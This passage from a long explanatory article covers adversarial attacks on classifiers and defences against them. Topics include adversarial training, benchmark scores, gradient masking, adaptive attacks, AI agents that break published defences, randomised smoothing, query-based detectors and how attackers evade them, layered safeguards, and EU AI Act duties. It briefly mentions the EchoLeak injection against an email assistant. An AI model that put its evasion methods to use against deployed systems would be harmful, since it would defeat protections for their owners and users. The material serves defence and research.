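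The same step makes the filter worse at classifying ordinary messages. A genuine message from a prize committee might also contain "prize" twice and "meeting" three times. The filter used to deliver that message and now blocks it, because the two word counts are its only inputs. A larger model is better able to separate the two messages, which fits Mądry and colleagues' finding that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to label ordinary inputs.

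The other drawback is computing time. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the usual ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computing.

Training on one-step attacks takes less computation than training on multi-step ones, but the resulting resistance can be misleading. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to ImageNet and found that it made networks resistant to one-step attacks. Some networks, however, labelled attacked images more accurately than unaltered ones, because the attack used the correct label to compute its change and the networks had learned to work out the label from that change.

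### How far the scores have risen

Most researchers compare their models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. It tests each model with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, some of which use gradients. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly under all four attacks. On CIFAR-10, the attacks are untargeted and may change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

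| CIFAR-10 model (budget of 8 levels) | Accuracy on ordinary images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Mądry and colleagues had reported 46% accuracy against their own strongest attack, so years of better attacks lowered it by only about two percentage points. That is an unusually good record for a defence. Their prediction that secure neural networks were "within reach" was less accurate.

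The loss of ordinary accuracy has shrunk from nearly eight points in 2017 to about one point for the 2024 model, although that model is also far larger than the ordinary network in the table and was trained on much more data. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes some loss as a common trade-off.

Robust accuracy has risen more slowly since 2020, and the 2024 model still led the ranking in April 2026. But the ranking had no entries newer than 2024, so researchers may have stopped submitting models rather than stopped improving them. An attacker can still change the label of 21% of the images that the leading model normally classifies correctly. Making it output a particular wrong label would be harder.

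Results depend heavily on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, RobustBench's leading model reaches 75.22% accuracy on ordinary images and 42.67% under attack with the same budget. Results also depend on the budget. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy fell from 47% at the smallest of four budgets to 11% at the largest.

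For ImageNet, RobustBench uses a budget of 4 levels (*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, 2026). *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) beat the previous record by 11.4 points with a method called AdvXL. Its largest model reached 83.9% on ordinary images and 71.0% under AutoAttack. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported a robust accuracy of 71.54%, presumably with the same budget. These scores look similar to those for CIFAR-10, but the ImageNet budget is half as large.

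### Would more data or computing close the gap?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far scale could take adversarial training. They trained hundreds of networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on computer-generated images, and fitted the loss under attack with a formula of the form

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. E depends on how realistic the generated images are. Even with perfectly realistic images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%.

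The researchers estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors then available. Their record model took a little over 10²¹ operations, roughly a billionth as many. It trained on 300 million generated images, 6,000 times the number in the original CIFAR-10 training set. An extrapolation across nine powers of ten can't be precise, but even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, the training would still be out of reach.

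Some of the remaining errors come from flaws in the benchmark. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the record model misclassified. In 727 of them, the original object was no longer clear, and some of these convincingly showed something else. One attack altered a horse so much that people disagreed with the label "horse". The team estimates that people would label about 90% of all the attacked test images correctly, which is close to the accuracy at which the formula levels off.

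Without those 727 images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. The exact figure depends on very few judges, all from the team that trained the model, and the images they saw were designed to fool the network, not people. But even with those 727 removed, the model fails on 1,902 images that people could still recognise, so bad test images explain only a small part of the gap.

The gains from generated training images may also be somewhat inflated. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues investigate whether such images resemble the test images closely enough to give models an unfair advantage.

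On ImageNet, scale has clearly helped. AdvXL used a very large network and about a billion web images, and saved time by doing most of the training on images shrunk to 84 pixels a side. But moving from the second-largest network to the largest raised robust accuracy only from 69.8% to 71.0% and left ordinary accuracy unchanged.

Evidence on other kinds of disturbance supports the same conclusion. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their resistance to random noise, masks and changes of style grew only with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each equal gain requires multiplying the data by the same factor. These disturbances were not computed from the models' gradients, so the results are weaker evidence of how the models would withstand a determined attacker.

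Results for text classifiers are more encouraging. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) analyses spam classifiers built from Pythia, a family of open language models. The aim was to reduce the success rate of a gradient-guided attack to 10% or less while keeping ordinary accuracy within two points of its starting value. The computing needed grew with model size N as N^0.6, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. As a share of the computing used to train the original language model, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Still, a spammer would probably be satisfied with getting one message in ten past a filter, so reaching this target doesn't make the filter safe.

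Extra computing can also be used when a model answers instead of when it is trained. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that this helps vision-language models resist attacks only if the attacked pictures are close enough to the training data. Some adversarial training can bring them closer, so the extra computing seems to supplement adversarial training more than replace it.

### Hiding the gradient

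Many defences, like the flattened score that Han and Rubinstein proposed, stopped the attack's calculation but left the adversarial examples in place. For example, if the owner of the linear dog classifier rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before computing the score, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the slopes are zero almost everywhere.

The attacker can compute the slopes as if the rounding weren't there and change each pixel by 0.02 as before. If pixel values are evenly spread, about one pixel in five crosses a rounding threshold and moves by a full 0.1. Each of these 2,000 pixels raises the score by 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, for a total of 4. The score rises from −2 to +2, as it did without the defence.

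In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called such defences "obfuscated gradients" and showed how to get round them. If a step in the model blocks the gradient, the attacker replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, but keeps the real step when checking the label. If the model adds random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs.

RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list includes several defences whose robust accuracy fell under further attacks. One of them, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes the gradients change abruptly. The listed model's robust accuracy was 18.50% in the standard test and 7.40% after further attacks. An attack designed for k-Winners-Take-All reduced the robust accuracy of a different network using it to 0.16%.

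Three other entries added a new part to a model that had already been adversarially trained. MeanSparse flattens small variations in the network's internal values, and the other defence adds a block meant to pull disturbed inputs back towards a stable state. Each entry improved on the standard test, but the improvement disappeared once somebody adapted the attack to the defence.

| Added part | Robust accuracy without it | With it, standard test | With it, adapted attack |
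|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the 2024 record model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on the previous record model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stabilising block, on a 2021 model | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All three models ended up slightly worse than the ones they were supposed to improve. The figures remove the evidence that the added parts helped, but they don't prove that the parts did harm, because the differences may be partly due to the extra effort that went into attacking these models. Adversarial training deserves more trust than these additions, since the underlying models kept nearly all their measured robustness.

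### Testing a defence against someone who knows it

An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. For example, suppose a system runs a detector that rejects suspicious pictures before the classifier labels them. An ordinary attack that fools only the classifier may set off the detector. An adaptive attacker searches for a picture that fools both:

minimise over δ: L( f(θ, x + δ), t ) + λ × D(x + δ)

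where D is the detector's suspicion score and λ sets how much it counts. If the detector has no useful slope, the attacker replaces it with an approximation or uses queries.

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break thirteen defences from leading conferences. The defences' developers had also tried to use such attacks, so knowing that a test should be adaptive is evidently not enough. A developer who wants the defence to succeed may stop after a few failed attacks, while an outsider has more reason to continue.

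Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They add that researchers no longer consider breaking a single defence worth publishing, so they tend to break many in one paper. Adaptive testing is slow, and RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* acknowledges that it cannot be standardised. RobustBench's ranking is therefore a useful first check, but a high score in the standard test can still overstate a model's robustness.

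Defences that train against a weak attack also still fail. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, a network trained on CIFAR-100 with a one-step method, which takes little compute, had a robust accuracy of 22.68% at the smallest attack budget and 0% at the largest. Training with a ten-step attack gave 23.78% and 4.13%. The one-step network had stopped learning to resist attacks in general and learned to defeat only the one used in training. Similarly, no spam classifier of any size in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* reached the target against the gradient-guided attack after training against randomly chosen words.

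### AI systems that break defences

If a language model can do adaptive testing, testing a defence no longer requires a few weeks of an expert's time. Carlini and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how well language models can do it. They started with 612,495 research papers, narrowed them down to 211 varied defences with published code, and tried to run each one. Most no longer worked, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions. The benchmark contains 51 real implementations, plus 24 simplified ones from a course on testing defences.

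An AI system receives a paper and its code, and has to produce images that fool the defended classifier. A program can check the result. In early 2025, an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences, where the best system broke 21%. Giving the models the paper that had already broken a defence made little difference, so their main difficulty was probably the messy code rather than a lack of ideas.

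Later that year, a combination of agents reached 87% on the exercises and 37% on the real defences. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so these figures probably underestimate what current systems can do. A success in the benchmark doesn't always prove that the original defence fails, because the team sometimes had to use a simplified version or settings that weren't ideal. But developers now have less excuse for publishing a defence that nobody has tried to break, and attackers may have the same tools.

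### Voting over noisy copies

Certified defences avoid the contest between defences and attacks by proving that no attack within a given distance can succeed. The most widely applicable is randomised smoothing, in the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave it in 2019. To label a photograph, the system

1. makes many copies of it;
2. adds fresh random noise to every pixel of every copy, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ;
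3. has an ordinary classifier label each copy;
4. returns the label with the most votes.

Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. The vote then can't change for any alteration with a Euclidean length below

R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, and

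R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64

The proof works because an attacker can only move the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. Moving it by a distance d leaves most of the old cloud overlapping the new one, so the votes can't change much. In the worst case for any classifier with these probabilities, they become

pA after the attack = Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ )

pB after the attack = Φ( Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ )

After a change of length 0.3, at least 75% of the noisy copies still get the original label and at most 25% get the runner-up. At 0.64, both bounds reach 50%, and the guarantee ends. This argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works or what the attacker knows about it. The classifier's training still matters, because a network trained without noisy pictures will label the copies badly.

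The system can only estimate pA from a sample of votes. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the label "dog", pA is at least about 0.87 with 99.9% confidence, which reduces the radius to 0.56. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, the radius can't exceed about 1.23, and 100,000 unanimous votes raise that limit only to about 1.9. An online photo service might accept the delay of collecting 100,000 votes, but a car approaching a junction has little time to do so.

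### How much can anyone certify?

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the chosen budget. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. In 2022, Carlini and others raised this to 71% by using an image generator to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it.

This is about the same as AdvXL's 71.0% under attack, but the two figures assume very different attack budgets. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes them all equally, a total length of 0.5 allows only a third of a grey level each. Changing every value by 4 levels has a length of about 6.1, about twelve times the certified radius. The attacker could instead use the whole 0.5 to change one value by 127 levels, which AdvXL's budget would forbid.

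The gap is clearer on CIFAR-10, where RobustBench lists one model with a proof for the usual budget of 8 levels. The model labels 44.73% of ordinary images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 32.24%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the proof covers almost every image that the model still labels correctly under attack. But its accuracy on ordinary images is so low that few people would use it. The entry dates from 2020, and RobustBench concentrates on tested defences, so better certified models may exist.

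This model's training method calculates lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer, when every pixel can take any value within the budget. It certifies the label if the lower bound on that label's logit is above the upper bound on every other logit. For the linear dog classifier, this gives the exact limit found earlier, a budget of 0.01. In a deep network, the range between the bounds widens at every layer, so the method often can't rule out an attack even when none exists.

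Another approach is to build the network with a small Lipschitz constant, so that its scores can only change slowly as the input changes. *LipShiFT* (2025) does this for a vision transformer, the design behind many recent image models, but reports that the result is not yet competitive with the best models of this kind.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same, so a wrong label can be certified too. If a classifier labels a dog as a cat, and also labels 90% of the noisy copies as cats, "cat" gets the same radius of 0.64 that a correct label would.

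The system cannot detect whether a picture has been altered. It can only certify that every picture within a given radius of the one it received would get the same label. If an attacker changed the original by more than that radius, the label may be wrong even though the certificate is valid.

The mismatch between measured distance and what people notice, which Gilmer and colleagues described, also limits certificates. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites an experiment in which shifting the hue and saturation of CIFAR-10 images, without changing their brightness, reduced some networks' accuracy to below 10%. A person can still recognise a dog in strange colours, but the shift may be too large in Euclidean distance for a certificate to cover. A certificate with a radius measured in pixel values also does not cover a bag placed over a road sign.

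With smoothing, there is also a small chance that the sample of votes was misleading. At 99.9% confidence, a service that certifies a million photographs could issue up to about 1,000 certificates with too large a radius. It can lower this number by collecting more votes or accepting smaller radii.

### Does the advice from 2020 still stand?

CERT/CC wrote in 2020 that adversarial training makes a model significantly harder to attack but doesn't guarantee that it is safe. Later results support both claims. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 0% for an ordinary network to 73.71%, but the remaining failures are far too common for a model that is the only protection against a determined attacker.

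CERT/CC's warning about hidden gradients has also held up well, as the added parts on RobustBench show. Its similar warning about preprocessing was a little too broad. Randomised smoothing alters the input before it reaches the model, but its guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows exactly what the system does. Cohen and colleagues published that guarantee a year before CERT/CC's note, which mentions no certified defences.

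CERT/CC's recommendation to test models with known attacks from public software libraries is not strong enough. A model that fails these tests is certainly vulnerable, but many defences passed them and still failed against an attack designed for that particular defence. An owner who relies on a defence should have somebody outside the development team try to break it, with full access and enough time.

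Adversarial training also requires choosing a budget, and the note gives no guidance on how to choose it. A mail filter trained only against added words may learn to ignore three extra mentions of "meeting" but still deliver an advertisement that spells "prize" as "pr1ze".

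## How can a system stay safe when its classifier can be fooled?

An owner who can't prevent wrong labels can still make them less likely to cause harm. CERT/CC's second recommendation is defence in depth, which means adding other safeguards around the model so that an attacker has to get past several. Spam filters and other security tools need this most, because they routinely receive hostile input. CERT/CC doesn't name specific safeguards, though. The catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues groups measures by whether they concern the data, the AI component, its embedding in the rest of the application, or its operation. The safeguards below mostly belong to the last two groups. Each lowers a factor in the earlier formula for expected harm, such as the chance that the attacker's input reaches the model or the size of the loss.

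### Controlling what reaches the model

A company with a face recognition lock at its entrance controls the lighting, the camera and how far visitors stand from it. If a guard asks everyone to take off their glasses, an attacker can't use printed frames like those Sharif and colleagues made. The guard doesn't need to know how the model works to block the attack this way.

Restricting what reaches the classifier fails where strangers control the input. A carmaker can't inspect every road for stickers, and a mail service has to accept messages from people it doesn't know. An online service could accept only photographs taken in its own app, but an attacker might then photograph an altered print.

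### Two classifiers, each fooled 20% of the time

If an attacker can fool one classifier, the owner can add another and require both to agree. Suppose, for illustration, that a door opens only if two face classifiers both recognise an employee, and that an impostor fools each of them in 20% of attempts. The chance of fooling both is

P(both fooled) = P(first fooled) × P(second fooled, given that the first is)

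A system might require an attacker to fool two classifiers, each of which is fooled by 20% of the attacker's inputs. If their failures are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the inputs fool both. But if 70% of the inputs that fool one also fool the other, 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% fool both. The second classifier then stops only 30% of the inputs that fool the first, instead of the 80% that the owner might have expected. An owner shouldn't assume independence, because adversarial examples often transfer between models. An attacker who designs inputs to fool both classifiers may succeed more often than 14% of the time.

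Requiring both classifiers to agree also makes it easier for an attacker to keep an employee out, because the attacker has to fool only one of them. The table is based on the assumption that the two classifiers are equally easy to fool into rejecting an employee.

| Attacker's goal (illustrative) | Independent failures | 70% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Get an impostor in (fool both) | 4% | 14% |
| Keep an employee out (fool at least one) | 36% | 26% |

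### Different sensors

Classifiers that use different sensors should share fewer weaknesses. Many self-driving systems combine cameras with radar or LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues point out that combining sensors protects a car only if an attacker can't disturb all of them at once. They 3D-printed an object that both the camera and the LiDAR system failed to detect. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), later researchers designed a single object to attack camera, LiDAR and radar together.

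An attacker may not need to fool every sensor, because the software that combines them may rely mostly on one. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including two object detectors. Strongly blurring the front camera's pictures lowered the two detectors' accuracy scores by about 25%, while removing 70% of the radar points lowered them by less than 3%. Such detectors commonly use the camera to propose objects and keep only the radar readings that match a proposal. If the camera misses a pedestrian, the software may therefore discard the radar echo that could have corrected the mistake.

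An attacker who computed an adversarial example might do more damage than the blur did. The 25% figure may also understate the effect on the front camera. The scores levelled off at nearly the same value under most of the strongest disturbances, probably because the car's other cameras still worked.

*Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) inserted matching false objects into camera and LiDAR data from 400 street scenes, and the detector accepted 342 of them (85.5%). This is weaker evidence than it looks. The false objects came from recordings of real cars and pedestrians, so a good detector should have found them. The detector was also based on PointPillars, a network designed for LiDAR alone, so the camera data may have made little difference. A real attacker would have to create both signals with lasers or similar equipment, aim them at the same spot and keep them within the same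 scan of roughly 100 milliseconds, which Khan and Hasan did not attempt.

### Checks across time

A brief error matters less if the system waits for confirmation. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) points out that an attack that hides an object has to last longer than the car's tracker remembers the object. If the tracker remembers objects for 30 frames and the camera takes 30 frames a second, hiding a pedestrian for half a second achieves nothing. Waiting before accepting a new object would similarly keep the car from reacting to a fake stop sign that flashes up on a billboard for an eighth of a second, although the car would also react later to real signs.

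Software can also look for implausible sequences of detections. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes one monitor that raises an alarm when an object keeps appearing and disappearing, and another that turns the highway code into logical checks. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) compares each detected object's position with the position that earlier motion suggests, and reports a 98% success rate at detecting false cars. The test did not cover attackers who keep up the deception over successive frames.

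The main weakness of checks across time is that a sticker on a stop sign may cause the same wrong label in most frames. Voting on whether each frame looks suspicious may work better than voting on the label, because the detector has another chance to detect the sticker in every frame. *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (2023) takes this approach with videos of altered traffic signs. *AD²* (2026) trains a classifier to find inconsistencies between overlapping cameras and between successive moments, but an attacker may be able to fool that classifier too.

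### Limiting queries and scores

An attack on an online service often begins long before the harmful input arrives, while the attacker is still testing versions of it. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, say that a service can easily stop attacks that rely on its scores by truncating the scores or adding noise to them. This overestimates noise, since an attacker can average it out with more queries. Neither defense would stop attacks that use only labels, which can take tens of thousands of similar queries.

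Limiting queries slows attacks that rely on querying the model repeatedly. If a service allows each account 100 queries a day, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes 100 days with one account, but only four days with 25. A query limit does not stop an attacker from using a public model to develop inputs that also fool the service's model.

### Spotting an attack from its queries

Query attacks tend to send many almost identical inputs, which ordinary users rarely do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a history of queries and looking for this pattern. They also devised a way to evade this detection by disguising each query enough to look new. According to *Blacklight* (2020), a persistent attacker could also evade it by spreading the queries over several accounts.

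*Blacklight* introduced a detector of the same name that compares queries from all accounts. For each picture, it

1. rounds the pixel values, so that tiny changes disappear;
2. computes short fingerprints of sections of the picture and keeps 50 of them;
3. compares these with the fingerprints of earlier queries;
4. rejects the query if about half of them match an earlier one.

This worked very well against attackers who didn't adapt. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, confirmed that it stopped every standard attack they tried. But an attacker can learn from each rejection that the last query was too similar to an earlier one. Feng and colleagues used this information to adapt six known attacks. The table gives the results for one of them, a targeted attack that estimates the gradient from random changes.

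| Classifier behind Blacklight | Success, standard attack | Success, adapted attack | Average queries when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| ImageNet (ordinary photographs) | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| Celebrity faces | 0% | 100% | 7,719 |

The extra queries cost between $1 and $18 at the prices of commercial services. Banning accounts did not help much either, since Feng and colleagues needed fewer than 25 accounts on average against a detector that bans them, and only two with the quickest attack. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) also reports an attack with random variations that Blacklight never detected.

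Making the detector stricter causes false alarms, because innocent queries can look alike too. A security camera, for example, may send thousands of pictures of the same corridor. Lee and colleagues therefore also check how the model's confidence changes from one query to the next. An attacker bases each query on the previous answers, so the confidence tends to drift in one direction. Lee and colleagues expect no such trend in pictures of a corridor. In their ImageNet tests, the new detector caught practically all the attack queries, and its false positive rate averaged 6%, compared with 42% for Blacklight.

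The paper gives contradictory definitions of its rates. If 6% is the share of innocent queries flagged, a service with a million innocent queries a day would get 60,000 false alarms a day. It would probably get fewer in practice, because camera stills made up 2,000 of the 7,000 innocent queries in the test. Lee and colleagues report that their detector also resists the adapted attacks from 2023. That claim needs an independent test, because many defences have failed once outsiders tried to break them.

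Monitoring can also reveal an attacker who is copying the model. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) notes that the substitute method of Papernot and colleagues produces very similar queries. Query monitoring is therefore useful for catching careless attackers and for providing evidence after an incident, but it shouldn't be the only defense.

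### Abstaining and asking a person

A system can decline to act on a doubtful label, most simply by abstaining when the model's confidence is low. This stops attacks that only just cross the decision boundary, but it does little against an attacker who keeps altering the input until the model is confident in the wrong label, as Carlini and Wagner's method allows.

A system with two classifiers can abstain when they disagree. In the illustrative case above, an attack fools exactly one classifier in 32% of attempts if the failures are independent, but in only 12% with a 70% overlap. The overlap therefore lets more attacks through and makes attacks harder to notice.

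A classifier that abstains on doubtful cases has to pass them on, often to a human reviewer. People do this job well when the attack relies on a small perturbation, because a slightly altered photograph of a dog still looks like a dog to them. But the reviewer has to see the photograph itself, not just the classifier's label and confidence score. Review works less well against a phishing page, which might deceive the reviewer too. It also fails if the attacker can create more doubtful cases than the reviewers can handle, or if the decision can't wait.

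### Limiting what a label can set off

The last safeguard limits the damage when all the others have failed. The accounting agent in the earlier illustration lost $27,600 per 100 tasks by paying 13.8 false invoices. If a person must approve any payment over $100 and catches the false invoices above that amount, the loss falls to at most $1,380. The attacker could then send many small invoices, so the agent also needs a daily limit on its total payments.

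The same principle would have helped against EchoLeak. An assistant that reads outside mail but can't open confidential files in the same session has nothing secret to pass on, even if a hostile message gets past its classifier. But the assistant would be less useful, since an employee may want it to compare a customer's email with an internal document.

A spending limit is probably the most dependable safeguard, because it works equally well against crude and sophisticated attacks. But it depends on ordinary software enforcing it. If the limit is only an instruction to the model, an attacker may be able to override it.

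### Which safeguard should come first?

The best defence depends on the harm a wrong label could do. If it could give an intruder access to something valuable, a second factor is the obvious priority. Suppose an impostor gets past a face lock in 16% of attempts, and the lock also requires a four-digit code and allows five guesses. Random guessing finds the code 0.05% of the time, so if the two checks fail independently, the chance of getting past both is 0.16 × 0.0005, or 0.008%. Independence is a much safer assumption here than for two face classifiers, because glasses that fool a camera don't help anyone guess a code. The protection disappears if the lock accepts either the face or the code, as many phones do, because an impostor then has to get past only one of them.

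When wrongful refusals cause harm, people need a way to appeal. Ben can't appeal if he doesn't know that the filter rejected his message, so the service should notify him and keep the message. The appeal should go to a person or an independent check, since the same classifier would probably repeat its mistake. Spammers can appeal too, so the service needs enough staff to handle their appeals.

A correction may come too late for a moving machine, so it needs a safe fallback for when its sensors disagree or give implausible readings. Zhou and colleagues recommend such a fallback for cars with severely degraded sensors. A warehouse robot can usually stop, while a car on a motorway might slow down gradually, increase its distance from other traffic and ask the driver to take over. But an attacker who can trigger the fallback can slow traffic at will, so the fallback has to be safe even when it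 starts unnecessarily.

### What the law and official guidance ask for

The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which is non-binding guidance, describes the design of mitigations as ad hoc and fallible because many machine learning tasks have no algorithm with proven security. It also warns about the drawbacks of adversarial training and randomised smoothing.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act makes some of this a legal duty. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, technical measures must prevent, detect, respond to and control attacks, including adversarial examples. It also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. A provider therefore can't rely on a good benchmark score alone, but "where appropriate" leaves much room to argue about how much protection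 is enough.

These duties don't apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI moved the start date for the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those uses include recruitment, critical infrastructure and some biometric systems. For AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the duties apply from 2 August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

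Several examples from earlier sections fall outside Article 15. Cars come under separate vehicle safety legislation. The list's entry on biometrics excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as the face lock on a phone, and the list doesn't include ordinary spam filters.

One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says that the new dates give the EU's standards committee time to publish them. Once a standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it will be presumed to meet the corresponding duties. An international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, already describes how to use formal methods to assess a neural network's robustness, but it covers only the network and not the safeguards around it.

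Legal 500 notes that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards are ready, so providers shouldn't count on another delay. Most systems on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although stricter rules apply to those intended for public authorities. Years after August 2028, a private clinic could therefore still be using a diagnostic classifier that never had to meet Article 15.
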